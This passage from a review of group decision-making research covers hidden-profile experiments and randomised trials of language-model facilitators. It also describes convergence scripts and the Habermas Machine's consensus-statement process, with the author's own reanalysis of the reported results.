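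Methods that make members re-examine their preferred option have done better. In an experiment reported in *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013), groups with a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the leading option, made better choices than groups that talked freely. Their members also reported more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Nicholson and colleagues asked groups to imagine that their hiring decision had failed, explain why, and then reconsider it. This improved both how well the groups shared information and the decisions they made.

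Timing and wording may matter too. In an experiment by Thürmer and colleagues, groups did better if they made an "if-then" plan to review, just before deciding, the advantages of the options they did not prefer. Merely resolving to do so helped less. Groups may also overlook fewer private facts when they believe that their problem has a demonstrably correct answer. Stasser and Stewart tested this idea with a murder mystery in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992).

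A program can therefore help with hidden profiles by asking every member for evidence about every option before anyone states a preference, then returning to the options that have received little evidence. It can also show who knows about what. In a 1995 experiment by Stasser and colleagues, groups shared more and decided better when members knew one another's areas of expertise. Software that hides names would need another way to show members' expertise.

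The program can help members weigh the facts by listing each one once beside the option it supports, so that repetition does not count as extra evidence, and then asking them to rank the options again. A language model can remove duplicates and sort the facts itself, but it could steer the group if it misjudges whether two facts are the same or which option a fact favours.

In *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012) likewise treat discussing information and processing it as separate problems, and argue that groups must improve both. An experimenter can measure discussion by counting the private facts the group mentions, and processing by recording each member's ranking before and after hearing them. If X, Y and Z had all seven facts for A on the screen and still ranked B first, more questions from a facilitator would not help them. The same two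 measurements would show where an LLM facilitator succeeds or fails on such a task.

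## Trials of language-model facilitators on tasks with a right answer

Two randomised trials published in 2026 added a language model to the text chat of groups working on a hidden profile, and their results conflict. Groups choosing a host city for a sporting event shared more facts with a model's help but did not make better choices. Groups choosing a job candidate agreed on the right person 57% of the time with a model and 33% without one. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports another trial, in which groups divided money among charities, a task with no right answer.

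### The city trial

For *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2026), Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues recruited 1,475 people online and formed 281 groups of five. Each group had to pick one of three fictional cities. The researchers wrote ten facts about each city and scored a good fact +1, a bad one −1 and a neutral one 0. Across all 30 facts, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. Each member received 14 or 15 of the facts, and on every member's sheet Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron 1 or 2. Five of Eldoron's seven good points, including its easy public transport, each appeared on only one member's sheet.

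Groups chatted by text for exactly ten minutes. Some had no facilitator. Some saw an opening message saying that people might have different information and asking them to encourage everyone to share it. The rest had a facilitator, either a sixth human participant or GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Both kinds of facilitator received the same core instruction to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep a scoreboard of pros and cons. Neither saw any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever a member addressed it.

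| | No facilitator | One-time reminder | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 70 | 71 | 70 | 70 |
| Extra facts mentioned, compared with no facilitator | – | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Every member added at least one new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Only the model reliably increased the number of facts groups mentioned (*d* = 0.61 against no facilitator). Groups with the model mentioned 1.6 more facts than those with the reminder and 2.5 more than those with a human facilitator. The gain seems to have come from quiet members, since the most active member of each group contributed no more than before. The model called on someone by name in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators.

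Comparing the model with a fixed reminder tests whether the model adds anything beyond asking people to share. It did add something, but the model posted about seven times and the reminder appeared only once. We therefore can't tell from this trial how much of the benefit came from the model reading the discussion and how much came from repeating the request.

None of this improved the choice. The differences in the last row are well within what chance would produce (*p* = 0.42). One reason is that the 2.9 extra facts were spread over three cities, only about one per city, and so hardly changed which city the mentioned facts favoured. They favoured Eldoron in 60% of the unfacilitated groups and 63% of the groups with the model.

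The larger loss came after the facts had been shared. In the groups with the model, the facts on the screen favoured Eldoron about 44 times out of 70, but the group chose it 16 times. In Alsobay and colleagues' statistical analysis, a change in Myloria's score was associated with an 86% larger shift in choices between the two than the same change in Eldoron's score. Members had all initially favoured Myloria and apparently kept giving more weight to what they heard about it. In 1996, Dennis had found the same gap between hearing facts and using them.

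### The hiring trial

José Córdova and colleagues ran the other trial, reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*. They formed 138 online groups of three to choose among three candidates for a professorship, each rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes. The researchers told participants that the right candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings and checked that they understood. Candidate A had four, and B and C had three each. All three members of a group saw the same four attributes, and each also saw two that the others did not. After chatting for at least five minutes, members voted separately, and each earned a bonus if all three chose A.

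The facilitator ran on GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, and decided whether to speak before deciding what to say:

1. Every ten seconds, the software checked the chat for a new message.
2. If it found one, GPT-5 scored three possible contributions from 0 to 100 for how much each would help at that moment. These were a summary, a nudge to a quiet member and a devil's-advocate message against an emerging agreement.
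3. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that contribution in under 75 words. Otherwise it stayed silent.
4. If anyone had posted in the meantime, the software discarded the contribution and started again.

A third of the groups had no facilitator. Another third gave each member their own facilitator, which messaged them privately, and the rest had one facilitator that posted to everyone.

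| | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| All three voted for A | 15 (33%) | 26 (57%) | 26 (57%) |
| All three voted for the same wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split vote | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Private facts about A mentioned, out of six | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The odds of a unanimous vote for A were 2.7 times higher with either kind of facilitator than without one. The difference was significant for each kind (*p* = 0.022) and for the two combined (*p* = 0.009). Córdova and colleagues report unanimous votes for wrong candidates and split votes only through odds ratios for unanimity, so the counts in the table are calculated from those ratios.

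The researchers excluded 48 groups, about a quarter of those they had formed, mostly because someone never cast a final vote. In the city trial, 11% of groups were excluded. If a facilitator affects who stays to the end, the remaining groups are no longer strictly comparable.

### Better choices or more agreement

Almost all of the measured gain comes from fewer split votes. Facilitated groups were much more likely to agree on a candidate, right or wrong. Among groups that did agree, 65% chose A without a facilitator, compared with 70% with private facilitators and 68% with a shared one.

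How much the decisions improved depends on what the split groups would have chosen by majority, which neither the paper nor its supplement reports. If a third of the split groups had two votes for A and were counted as right, accuracy would be about 49% without a facilitator and 62% with one, a gain of 13 points instead of 24. If the split groups had a majority for A as often as the unanimous groups chose it, the gain would be three to five points. If none had a majority for A, the gain would still be 24 points.

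This trial scores a group that votes two to one for the best candidate the same as a group that chose wrongly, although a committee that splits this way usually hires that person. Agreement still has some value to a committee that has to fill a post. The city trial instead counted the decision that most of a group's members reported. The reports were unanimous in 254 of its 281 groups, so a model had little room to improve its score by producing agreement.

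A supplementary analysis by Córdova and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They worked out which candidate each member should have preferred after the chat, given that member's own sheet and everything the others had mentioned. Among groups where this evidence favoured A for at most one of the three members, 6 of 28 (21%) still voted unanimously for A without a facilitator, compared with 25 of 56 (45%) with one. Those 25 groups accounted for nearly half of the facilitated groups' right answers. Members may have trusted a colleague who had the evidence, or the facilitator may have helped them settle on whichever candidate was ahead.

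When the evidence favoured A for all three members, facilitated groups agreed on A in 23 of 31 cases and unfacilitated groups in 9 of 15. This difference could mean the model also helped people use the facts they had heard, but the numbers are too small to tell.

### Could the city trial have detected the same gain?

Alsobay and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a difference of two facts and did no such calculation for decisions. Even so, 70 groups per condition would have been enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the hiring trial. If the true rates had been 33% without a model and 57% with one, a standard two-sided test would have detected the difference about 82% of the time.

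The trial also limits how much the model could have helped. With a model, 16 of 70 groups chose Eldoron, compared with 22 of 70 without, a difference of −8.6 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.31 × 0.69/70 + 0.23 × 0.77/70) ≈ 0.075,

or 7.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −23 to +6. A gain of 24 points is far outside it. A more modest gain is harder to rule out in advance, since the trial had only a 23% chance of detecting a rise of ten points.

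Chance is unlikely to explain the conflict. The two estimates of the model's effect differ by about 32 points, with a standard error of 11, and sampling error alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 200 pairs of trials. Some of the gap probably arises because the hiring trial scored only unanimous votes. The rest must come from differences in the tasks, the participants or the facilitators.

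### Members who already favour the right option

The most important difference between the tasks is probably which options the members favoured at the start. In the city trial, every member's sheet favoured the same wrong city. In the hiring trial, one member's sheet favoured A, another's B and the third's C, so the group began in disagreement, with one member favouring the right candidate. This fits earlier experiments by Stasser and Titus and by Dennis and colleagues, in which early support for the best option, or early disagreement, was associated with better choices.

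Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, had 81 teams of students in Germany choose the best of four pilots. The teams talked face to face for up to 30 minutes. Some could also use a laptop to type to Alex, a GPT-3.5 chatbot that the researchers introduced as a team member. One version of Alex worked with three people and had all the information about the pilots. The other worked with two people and had only the information a third would have had.

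| | People only | Alex with all the facts | Alex with one member's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Share of private facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Chose the best pilot | 7 (28%) | 19 (68%) | 8 (29%) |

Of the fifteen teams that chose correctly without the fully informed Alex, fourteen had at least one member who had preferred the best pilot before the discussion. As in the city trial, teams that used the partly informed Alex discussed more private facts but chose no better.

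The success of the fully informed version is weak evidence about facilitation, because the researchers had given Alex every fact and the rule for weighing them, and confirmed that it recommended the best pilot. Teams did better by taking advice from a program that already had the answer, but their 68% success rate was lower than if they had always followed it. The version with one member's facts recommended a wrong candidate, and about 41% of its teams accepted that recommendation.

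If starting preferences explain the conflict, the facilitator from the hiring trial should help much less when all of a group's members start out favoring the same wrong answer. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that aligning members' preferences would make their task harder. Alsobay and colleagues have published their software and all the model's messages, so another team could test this by running the GPT-5 facilitator on the city task.

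### A clear rule and a map of who knows what

The hiring task was also easier to solve once members had shared the facts, because participants knew that the answer depended on a count of exceptional ratings. In the city trial, nobody told participants that every fact carried equal weight, and a reasonable person might care more about traffic than nightlife. When the researchers asked 119 other people to rate the facts, 17% thought past complaints about noise should rule a city out. Some groups may have chosen Myloria more because they disagreed with the scoring than because they failed to pool information. The hiring trial's clear rule may also have encouraged members to look for missing facts. Believing that a problem has a correct answer seemed to have that effect in Stasser and Stewart's murder mystery.

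The GPT-5 facilitator's summaries fit this rule closely because its prompt asked it to list how many exceptional, good and average ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate. Such a summary gives the current standings under the scoring rule and counts each fact once, however often people repeat it. Graetz's chat groups had struggled to assemble this kind of table. The city facilitator also kept a tally of pros and cons, but members had to decide for themselves how much each one mattered.

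The summary counts only what people have said, so it can also mislead. If the member who favours B talks first and the others say little, it will show B ahead.

Córdova and colleagues describe their facilitator as blind to the answer, and it never saw the candidates' ratings. But the shared facilitator's prompt listed all ten attributes and which participant held each private one, so it could work out that nobody had mentioned teaching and which member could supply the rating. A private facilitator's prompt listed only the four public attributes and the two that its own member held privately. In the city trial, GPT-4o had neither kind of list. Knowing one another's expertise had helped Stasser's groups in 1995, so the full list might explain why groups with a shared facilitator mentioned more private facts. Groups with private facilitators chose correctly just as often without it, though.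 In a real committee someone would have to supply the list, and people often don't know what their colleagues know.

The trials' other differences may matter less. The hiring trial paid $2.80 plus a $1.50 bonus for a right answer, while the city trial paid everyone a flat $3.75. The bonus alone seems unlikely to explain the difference in results, since Lightle and colleagues also paid for right answers and their groups still did worse than guessing. Group size also differed, and three people are easier to coordinate than five. GPT-5 is a much stronger model than GPT-4o, but neither trial compared models on the same task, so it is unclear how much of the gain a better model would explain.

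*The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making* (Hsu, 2026), a thesis from Taiwan's National Chengchi University, tested two of the facilitator's functions separately. It added an AI agent to three-person groups on the messaging app LINE. The agent asked members for information, integrated what they had said, did both or stayed silent. Asking led people to reveal more private facts but lowered the quality of their decisions, and integrating did not get them to share enough to decide better. The two functions worked better together than alone, which supports the hiring trial's combination of nudges and summaries. But groups with the silent agent made the most accurate decisions. Hsu attributes this to agents that interrupted without meeting the group's needs, and lists members' initially correct preferences among the study's limitations.

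### When to speak

The two facilitators followed very different rules about when to post. In the city trial, GPT-4o's messages averaged 79 words, and each group received around 550 words from it in ten minutes. Reading that much at 240 words a minute would take more than two minutes, during which the chat continued. Human facilitators sent nine messages averaging nine words each. Members rated the model as more distracting than the human facilitators, though neither rating was high.

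The GPT-5 facilitator in the hiring trial spoke only when it judged that a message would help. Its scoring guide put "moderate need" at 60 to 70 and "strong need" at 80 to 100, so the threshold of 70 ruled out most moderate cases. The guide also called for lower scores when a discussion had just begun or when the facilitator had recently made the same kind of contribution. The software discarded a facilitator message if a member posted before it was ready. Because the median gap between messages was 14 seconds, and the software had to score the discussion and write a reply in that time, the facilitator probably spoke mostly during lulls.

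This seems a sensible way to avoid interrupting, but the trial does not show that it works better than a fixed schedule. Córdova and colleagues chose the threshold from the scoring guide and a few pilot conversations. To test timing alone, researchers would have to give two sets of groups the same model and the same kinds of message, and let the model choose when to send them in only one set.

Research on timing alone suggests that models have difficulty choosing when to speak. *ProACT* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 3,244 examples from group conversations. When simply asked for its next message, a model replied even where the right response was silence, and judges rated 34.8% of those replies inappropriate. Making the model first diagnose whether the group needed help improved its contributions, but it then tended to stay silent in some cases, many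 of them ambiguous, where it could have been useful.

*When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) replays recorded conversations and has a model choose when to contribute. People who read the same conversations had marked the ideal turns and the range of acceptable turns. Models had difficulty finding a suitable turn and tended to speak too early. This could be especially harmful in a hidden profile, because a summary of the first few facts mostly repeats what everyone already knows, and the group might mistake it for a conclusion.

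Even a well-timed message may not improve the group's decision. *ProACT* and *When Should AI Chime In?* measure whether people find a contribution appropriate. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) likewise scores a facilitator's choices against an expert baseline, at 736 decision points from 87 sessions. The facilitator in the city-choice task received good ratings for drawing out and summarising information, but its groups still chose the wrong city.

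### Private and public messages

In the hiring trial, 26 of 46 groups with a private facilitator got the right answer, as did 26 of 46 groups with a shared one. With so few groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −20 to +20 percentage points, so the trial does not show that the two kinds of facilitator are equivalent.

Shared and private facilitators also seem to have worked in different ways. Groups with a shared facilitator mentioned significantly more private facts about A than unfacilitated groups did. Groups with private facilitators did not, but they repeated facts that everyone knew roughly half as often, after adjusting for how much they talked and how many different facts they covered. Private facilitators did not make the evidence more complete. In 13 of their 46 groups, the evidence favoured A for at least two members, compared with 18 of the unfacilitated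 groups and 23 of those with a shared facilitator.

Córdova and colleagues suggest that private messages may help members take seriously facts that go against their preferences. This is plausible, because a facilitator can repeat such facts without starting an argument. But it is a guess made after seeing the results, and private facilitators may simply have made members more willing to agree.

Private messages spare people embarrassment. Some participants in the city trial said the model's public requests had made them feel singled out. Córdova and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Do and colleagues in which private nudges worked better than public ones, though participants thought private messages made the process less transparent. Private messages also make it harder to notice a model steering the group. Three members could each receive a different account of the discussion, slightly favouring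 a different candidate, and no one would see all three. A committee that used private facilitators would need to keep every message so that someone could inspect them afterwards.

### Language models as devil's advocates

Language models are a natural choice for devil's advocate, since people who argue against their colleagues risk becoming unpopular. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested one in groups that already had recommendations from an AI system. The devil's advocate disputed either the recommendation or the majority's view. Disputing the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups rely on the AI system appropriately.

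Later experiments tested whether a model could support people who disagree with more powerful colleagues. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member said the model's objections made disagreeing less lonely: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." The effect on decisions was subtle, and another junior member doubted the extra effort was worthwhile if the outcome stayed the same.

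*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compared a model that wrote its own counterarguments with one that paraphrased a dissenter's comments to hide who had written them. The counterarguments improved the atmosphere, but the paraphrasing often left participants feeling less safe and less satisfied. Paraphrasing an objection may therefore hide who made it without making that person feel protected.

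In the hiring trial, the devil's-advocate message reached 56% of participants with private facilitators and 76% of those with a shared one. Nearly everyone also received summaries, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the counterarguments. The facilitator challenged whichever candidate the group was agreeing on and gave strong reasons for a rival. In the unfacilitated groups, 15 of the 23 unanimous votes were for the right candidate. If agreement during the chat was about as accurate as these final votes, the facilitator would have argued against the right candidate in roughly two cases out of three.

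The city task would suit a devil's advocate better, because 69% of unfacilitated groups chose a wrong city and members' preferences all favoured the same wrong city. The GPT-4o facilitator in that trial had no instruction to challenge an agreement. Adding one would test more directly whether a model can change a group's mind.

### Trained facilitators and standing teams

These experiments do not show whether a model can replace a skilled human facilitator. The human facilitators in the city trial were participants from the same online pool, working from a short instruction, and 23% of them never addressed a member directly. GPT-4o drew out 2.5 more facts than they did, but this is closer to a comparison with a colleague asked to chair at short notice. A professional would usually help plan the meeting and might stop the group to make it compare its options properly. Dennis and Wixom's review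 associated this kind of guidance with better decisions. Córdova and colleagues used no human facilitators, noting that most groups meet without one. According to Alsobay and colleagues, professionals in the United States typically charge between $1,500 and $3,000 a day, so for many committees the realistic alternative to a model is no facilitator.

The evidence on established teams is also indirect. The city and hiring trials used strangers who met once by text, and Zercher and colleagues used students who met in a laboratory. An employee whom the model prompts by name in front of a manager may feel obliged to answer and careful about what to say, whereas a stranger can ignore the prompt without consequence. Members of an established team also know more about one another's expertise, which could make a facilitator's list of who knows what less useful, or at least easier to write.

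All of these groups were also using their facilitator or chatbot for the first time, in sessions of 30 minutes or less. Fuller and Dennis's teams needed only two days to make up for a tool poorly suited to their task, so a committee that met with the same model every month might learn to use it better, or it might stop reading the model's messages. Córdova and colleagues also raise the possibility that groups would come to depend on the facilitator and lose some of their ability to organise a discussion without it.

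## Experiments on narrowing options and reaching agreement

Software that lets everyone type at once can leave a group with more ideas than it can sort. Three groups of senior executives at an American financial company each spent fifteen minutes typing obstacles to the company's goals, and coders later found 620 different problems in their 325 comments. Such a group has to shorten the list and then agree on something. Researchers have mostly judged these steps by how short the list became and how closely the members agreed, and neither measure shows whether the group kept or chose the best option.

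### Scripts for sorting a long list

*Exploring the Effects of a Convergence Intervention on Ideation Artifacts* (Badura, Read and colleagues, 2009) describes the executives' session. Two of the researchers, Robert Briggs and Gert-Jan de Vreede, belong to a school called collaboration engineering, which divides group work into stages and gives facilitators a script for each. In the narrowing stage, which they call *convergence*, a group cuts the number of ideas and makes sure its members understand the remaining ones in the same way. Facilitators report that convergence takes more skill to lead than any other stage.

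The executives used a script called FastFocus:

1. Each member receives a different page of the brainstorming comments.
2. Members take turns to pick an important idea from their page or to put one into their own words.
3. The facilitator checks the idea for repetition, relevance, clarity and level of detail, then adds it to a list on the public screen.
4. Everyone swaps pages and repeats the process until nobody has anything to add.

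After 45 minutes per group, the three lists held a total of 81 statements. Coders split these into 145 simple problems, 76% fewer than in the original comments. The share of ambiguous entries fell from 52% to 6%. "Need faster computers", for example, counted as ambiguous because it could describe a problem or a solution. The reduction in problems is weak evidence that the script works, since deleting three in four problems at random would shorten the lists as much. The fall in ambiguity is better evidence, because random deletion would not produce it.

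Two months later, two of the groups combined their lists and voted on the importance of every item. Each group ranked some problems that it had discarded above most of those it had kept. A shortage of staff and training came first in one group's vote and second in the other's. The published table shows this item as missing from both groups' lists, which cannot be right, because it must have come from one of them. The executives' priorities may have changed over the two months, but the vote still suggests that a shortened list can leave out what matters most. The study had no comparison group to show whether another method would have kept more of the important problems.

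*Beyond Brainstorming* (Seeber, de Vreede and colleagues, 2017) reports a controlled experiment in which 61 teams of four or five students proposed relief measures for a flooded city. Most teams spent 20 minutes generating ideas and 30 minutes narrowing them with a facilitator who followed a script. Under *attention guidance*, the facilitator divided the list into parts, gave members short time limits for choosing an idea and asked them to clarify it. Under *discussion encouragement*, the facilitator invited members to discuss the ideas. Some teams received both, and others worked for 50 minutes with neither.

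Raters then checked whether each relevant idea on the final list specified seven details: why, who, what, how, when, where and under what condition. If a list has *n* ideas and idea *i* specifies *d<sub>i</sub>* of these details, its score is

quality = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *d<sub>i</sub>*/7.

"Hand out blankets" specifies only what to do and scores 0.14. "The fire service hands out blankets at the school tonight" adds who, where and when, and scores 0.57.

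| | No discussion encouragement | Discussion encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| No attention guidance | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Attention guidance | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Both scripts raised the score significantly, and guidance had by far the larger effect. But the facilitators giving guidance asked questions such as "Could you specify in a bit more detail?", which requested exactly what the raters counted. Teams without a script had no separate stage for clarifying their ideas. The score also doesn't measure which ideas a team kept, so a team that discarded its best idea could still score well.

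A fairer test would give every team the same list, including some ideas that experts had rated highly, and count how many of those the team kept. *Understanding methodological differences to study convergence* offers some support for this design. In that laboratory experiment, groups that narrowed a list the researchers supplied did not differ significantly from groups that narrowed their own.

### Early experiments on consensus

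Group members may still want different things once the group has a short list. Watson, DeSanctis and Poole studied this situation in *Using a GDSS to Facilitate Group Consensus* (1987; published as a journal article in 1988). They used Minnesota's task of dividing money among six projects, which stood for theoretical, economic, aesthetic, social, political and religious values. A questionnaire confirmed that students' allocations followed their values, so finding a missing fact could not settle their disagreements.

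The experiment involved 82 groups of three or four students who were already working together on class assignments. Each student divided the money alone, then with the group, then alone again, so that the researchers could measure consensus. As in Minnesota's other studies, some groups used the software, some followed its steps on paper and some had no help.

A meeting structure improved consensus, but groups using the software did not end with significantly more consensus than groups using paper or groups with no help. The software did not make influence over the final allocation more equal either. Watson and colleagues observed that software users talked to one another less and discussed the procedure more than the issues. The benefit appears to have come from the structure, while operating the computer took some of the members' attention.

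*A Study of Collaborative Group Work With and Without Computer-Based Support* found in an experiment that groups using Arizona's software took longer and were less likely to reach consensus than groups using manual methods, although members of the computer-supported groups participated more equally. The pooled reviews also found less agreement in computer-supported groups. This need not be a failure of the software, because a group has more disagreement to resolve if quieter members contribute more, and some of the agreement in ordinary meetings may exist only because those members kept quiet.

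Giving someone responsibility for the discussion may do more for agreement than better displays. Hiltz, Johnson and Turoff (1991), in *Group Decision Support*, asked 24 groups of five professionals and managers to rank a set of items by computer conference. Groups that elected a leader reached higher consensus. (The experimenters also tested regular tables showing each item's average rank and how far members agreed on it.)

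*Facilitator Influence in Group Support Systems* describes a paradox in which human facilitators should not make the group's decision but cannot help the group without influencing its outcomes. Facilitators may also have aims of their own. Researchers can test a language model's influence more easily than a person's because they can run the same model with many groups.

### When to write and when to talk

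*Media synchronicity theory*, which Alan Dennis, Joseph Valacich and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, offers an explanation of why software might help groups collect information but not agree on it. Communication, in this theory, consists of two processes. People pass on information, and they settle what it means. (The theory calls the second process "convergence" too, but here the word refers to reaching a shared interpretation, with or without a shorter list.)

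Lean, slow media such as email suit passing on information, while fast, rich media such as conversation suit settling its meaning. With email, the writer can revise before sending, the reader can reread, and several people can write at once. That helps when each person has many facts to send and others need time to absorb them, but a reader who misunderstands may not find out for hours. In a conversation, a listener can ask "do you mean this year's budget?" and get an answer in seconds, but only one person can speak at a time and nothing remains to reread.

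Most decisions need both, so under the theory groups should use a mixture. A committee choosing a supplier might circulate the bids and written comments on Monday, then meet on Wednesday to work out why two members read a delivery clause differently. Groups whose members know each other well should need less conversation, because they already share much of the background that conversation would establish.

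The theory fits several earlier results. Dennis's hidden-profile groups exchanged more facts by computer but did not act on them, and his 1996 meta-analysis found better decisions when groups could combine typing with talk. Graetz's telephone groups did at least as well as those meeting in person, which suggests that quick replies matter more than seeing each other's faces. However, Fjermestad found the highest share of favourable results among groups making decisions online at different times, where conversation was impossible. The theory gives no way to weigh the benefit of having time to think against the drawback of slow replies. These results are not an independent test of the theory, because Dennis produced some of them before or while developing it.

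### Structured disagreement online

Researchers have also tested whether a group should argue deliberately before it agrees. In *dialectical inquiry*, part of the group prepares a recommendation and lists the assumptions behind it, another part prepares a rival recommendation from opposing assumptions, and the two sides debate until they agree on a plan. In *constructive consensus*, members discuss their views openly, without assigned sides, and look for a decision everyone can accept.

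*Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (2005) compared debate and consensus procedures in groups that worked together online over several sessions. The effectiveness of the groups' decisions did not differ between the two procedures. Members who had debated thought they had evaluated the options in greater depth, while members of consensus groups accepted the decision more readily and were more willing to work together again.

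If neither procedure produces better decisions, consensus seems better for a standing committee, which has to carry out the decision and meet again. But an experiment that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. Debate should also help more when the group's first preference is wrong, as it was in the hidden-profile experiments where a devil's advocate helped.

### How the Habermas Machine works

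*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to produce agreement with a language model, a Google DeepMind system that collects participants' views separately and writes a statement they might all endorse. The researchers named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

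The system consists of two fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. One writes statements. The other is a *reward model*, which predicts how much a particular person would agree with a particular statement. For a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?", a group of up to five people goes through these steps:

1. Each person takes five minutes to write an opinion in private, with reasons.
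2. The first model reads all the opinions and writes sixteen candidate statements for the group.
3. The reward model predicts how each person would rank the sixteen, from that person's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats this process to produce several winners.
5. The participants rate and rank those statements themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
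6. Each person writes a private critique of it.
7. The system writes and selects revised statements, using the critiques as well as the opinions. The participants rank these too, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. Participants don't have to speak to each other, much as when a mediator meets each party to a dispute in private.

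The predicted election in steps 3 and 4 most affects which statements people see. In this invented example, Ana wants to lower the voting age, Ben wants to keep it at 18, and Cara favours caution. The first model has written three statements, and the reward model predicts each person's agreement on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | A: lower it to 16 for all elections | B: keep it at 18 | C: try 16 in local elections, then review |
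|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9 (1st) | 0.1 (3rd) | 0.6 (2nd) |
| Ben | 0.1 (3rd) | 0.9 (1st) | 0.5 (2nd) |
| Cara | 0.5 (2nd) | 0.2 (3rd) | 0.8 (1st) |

Each statement is one person's favourite, so a simple vote would end in a three-way tie. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. Ana and Cara prefer A to B, so A beats B by 2 to 1. Ben and Cara prefer C to A, and Ana and Cara prefer C to B, so C beats both by 2 to 1 and wins.

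If the majorities formed a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the Schulze method would compare the strength of the chains of majorities linking each pair. In a group of three, every majority in such a circle has the same strength, so the statements would tie and the system would need another rule to choose between them. The method also prevents similar statements from splitting the vote, which matters when several of a model's sixteen candidates are nearly identical.

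Now suppose Cara's careful wording causes an error in the reward model, which predicts her scores as 0.8 for A and 0.5 for C. Then A beats both rivals by 2 to 1, and this one error gives the group the statement Ben likes least. A rule that picked the statement with the highest minimum score would still return C, whose lowest score is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for each of the others. Choosing a voting rule therefore also means deciding how much one person's strong objection should count.

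In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that they prefer rankings to scores because adding up scores assumes that one person's 0.9 means the same as another's, and it rewards people who exaggerate. They also report that an earlier version of the system was tested with several rules that used scores, including one based only on the most dissatisfied member's score.

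### Results of the Habermas Machine

In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and wrote statements for the group, earning a bonus for each one the group preferred to the machine's. There was no critique stage. Participants preferred the machine's statements to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

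The advantage is modest, and the mediators were amateurs with some training. A separate panel of 155 judges rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the mediators'. Their ratings showed no reliable difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

Across three sets of groups, participants preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. To test whether people favoured a revision simply because they had worked on it, the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the statements. Participants still ranked the statements informed by critiques more highly.

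Tessler and colleagues then tested whether the process changed people's positions. They measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of the issue. A group of five that splits 3 to 2 scores 20, a 4 to 1 split scores 60 and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so this is roughly one net change of mind for every five group discussions. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%.

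Another 75 groups read one another's opinions without receiving group statements, and their agreement did not change. This is evidence that the gain did not come merely from learning what others thought. But agreement also rose in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the researchers suggest that the benefit may come from private mediation itself, whoever writes the statement.

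### Minorities and movement towards the majority

A system that maximises approval could satisfy the majority and ignore everyone else. To check for this, the researchers used a program that represents the meaning of text as numbers to place opinions and statements on a scale from disagreement to agreement. Minority members made up 29% of the people in divided groups, and their opinions had a matching weight of 0.29 in the first statements. The weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, probably because people in the minority had more to criticise.

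That result concerns the text of the statements, whereas participants' own positions moved more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A dissenter could therefore read a statement that gave extra space to the minority's concerns and still join the majority. This shift might be a fair result of hearing good arguments, or the careful wording might have made the majority's position easier to accept. The measurements cannot distinguish between these explanations.

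The strongest test of political influence came from a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population. Every group discussed the same nine questions, and exploratory analyses found that opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five. Support rose from 60% to 75% for reducing the number of people in prison, and from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. Views on Brexit did not change.

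Separate groups had shifted their opinions in the same direction, perhaps because they had found the better arguments or because the machine's statements were slanted that way. The researchers found no significant link between slant in the statements and the change in opinion (*p* = 0.15). This is somewhat reassuring, but their text scale correlated only moderately with people's stated positions (0.64), so it might miss a subtle slant. Additional groups discussing the same questions without the machine would have provided a more direct check.

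### Objections and later work

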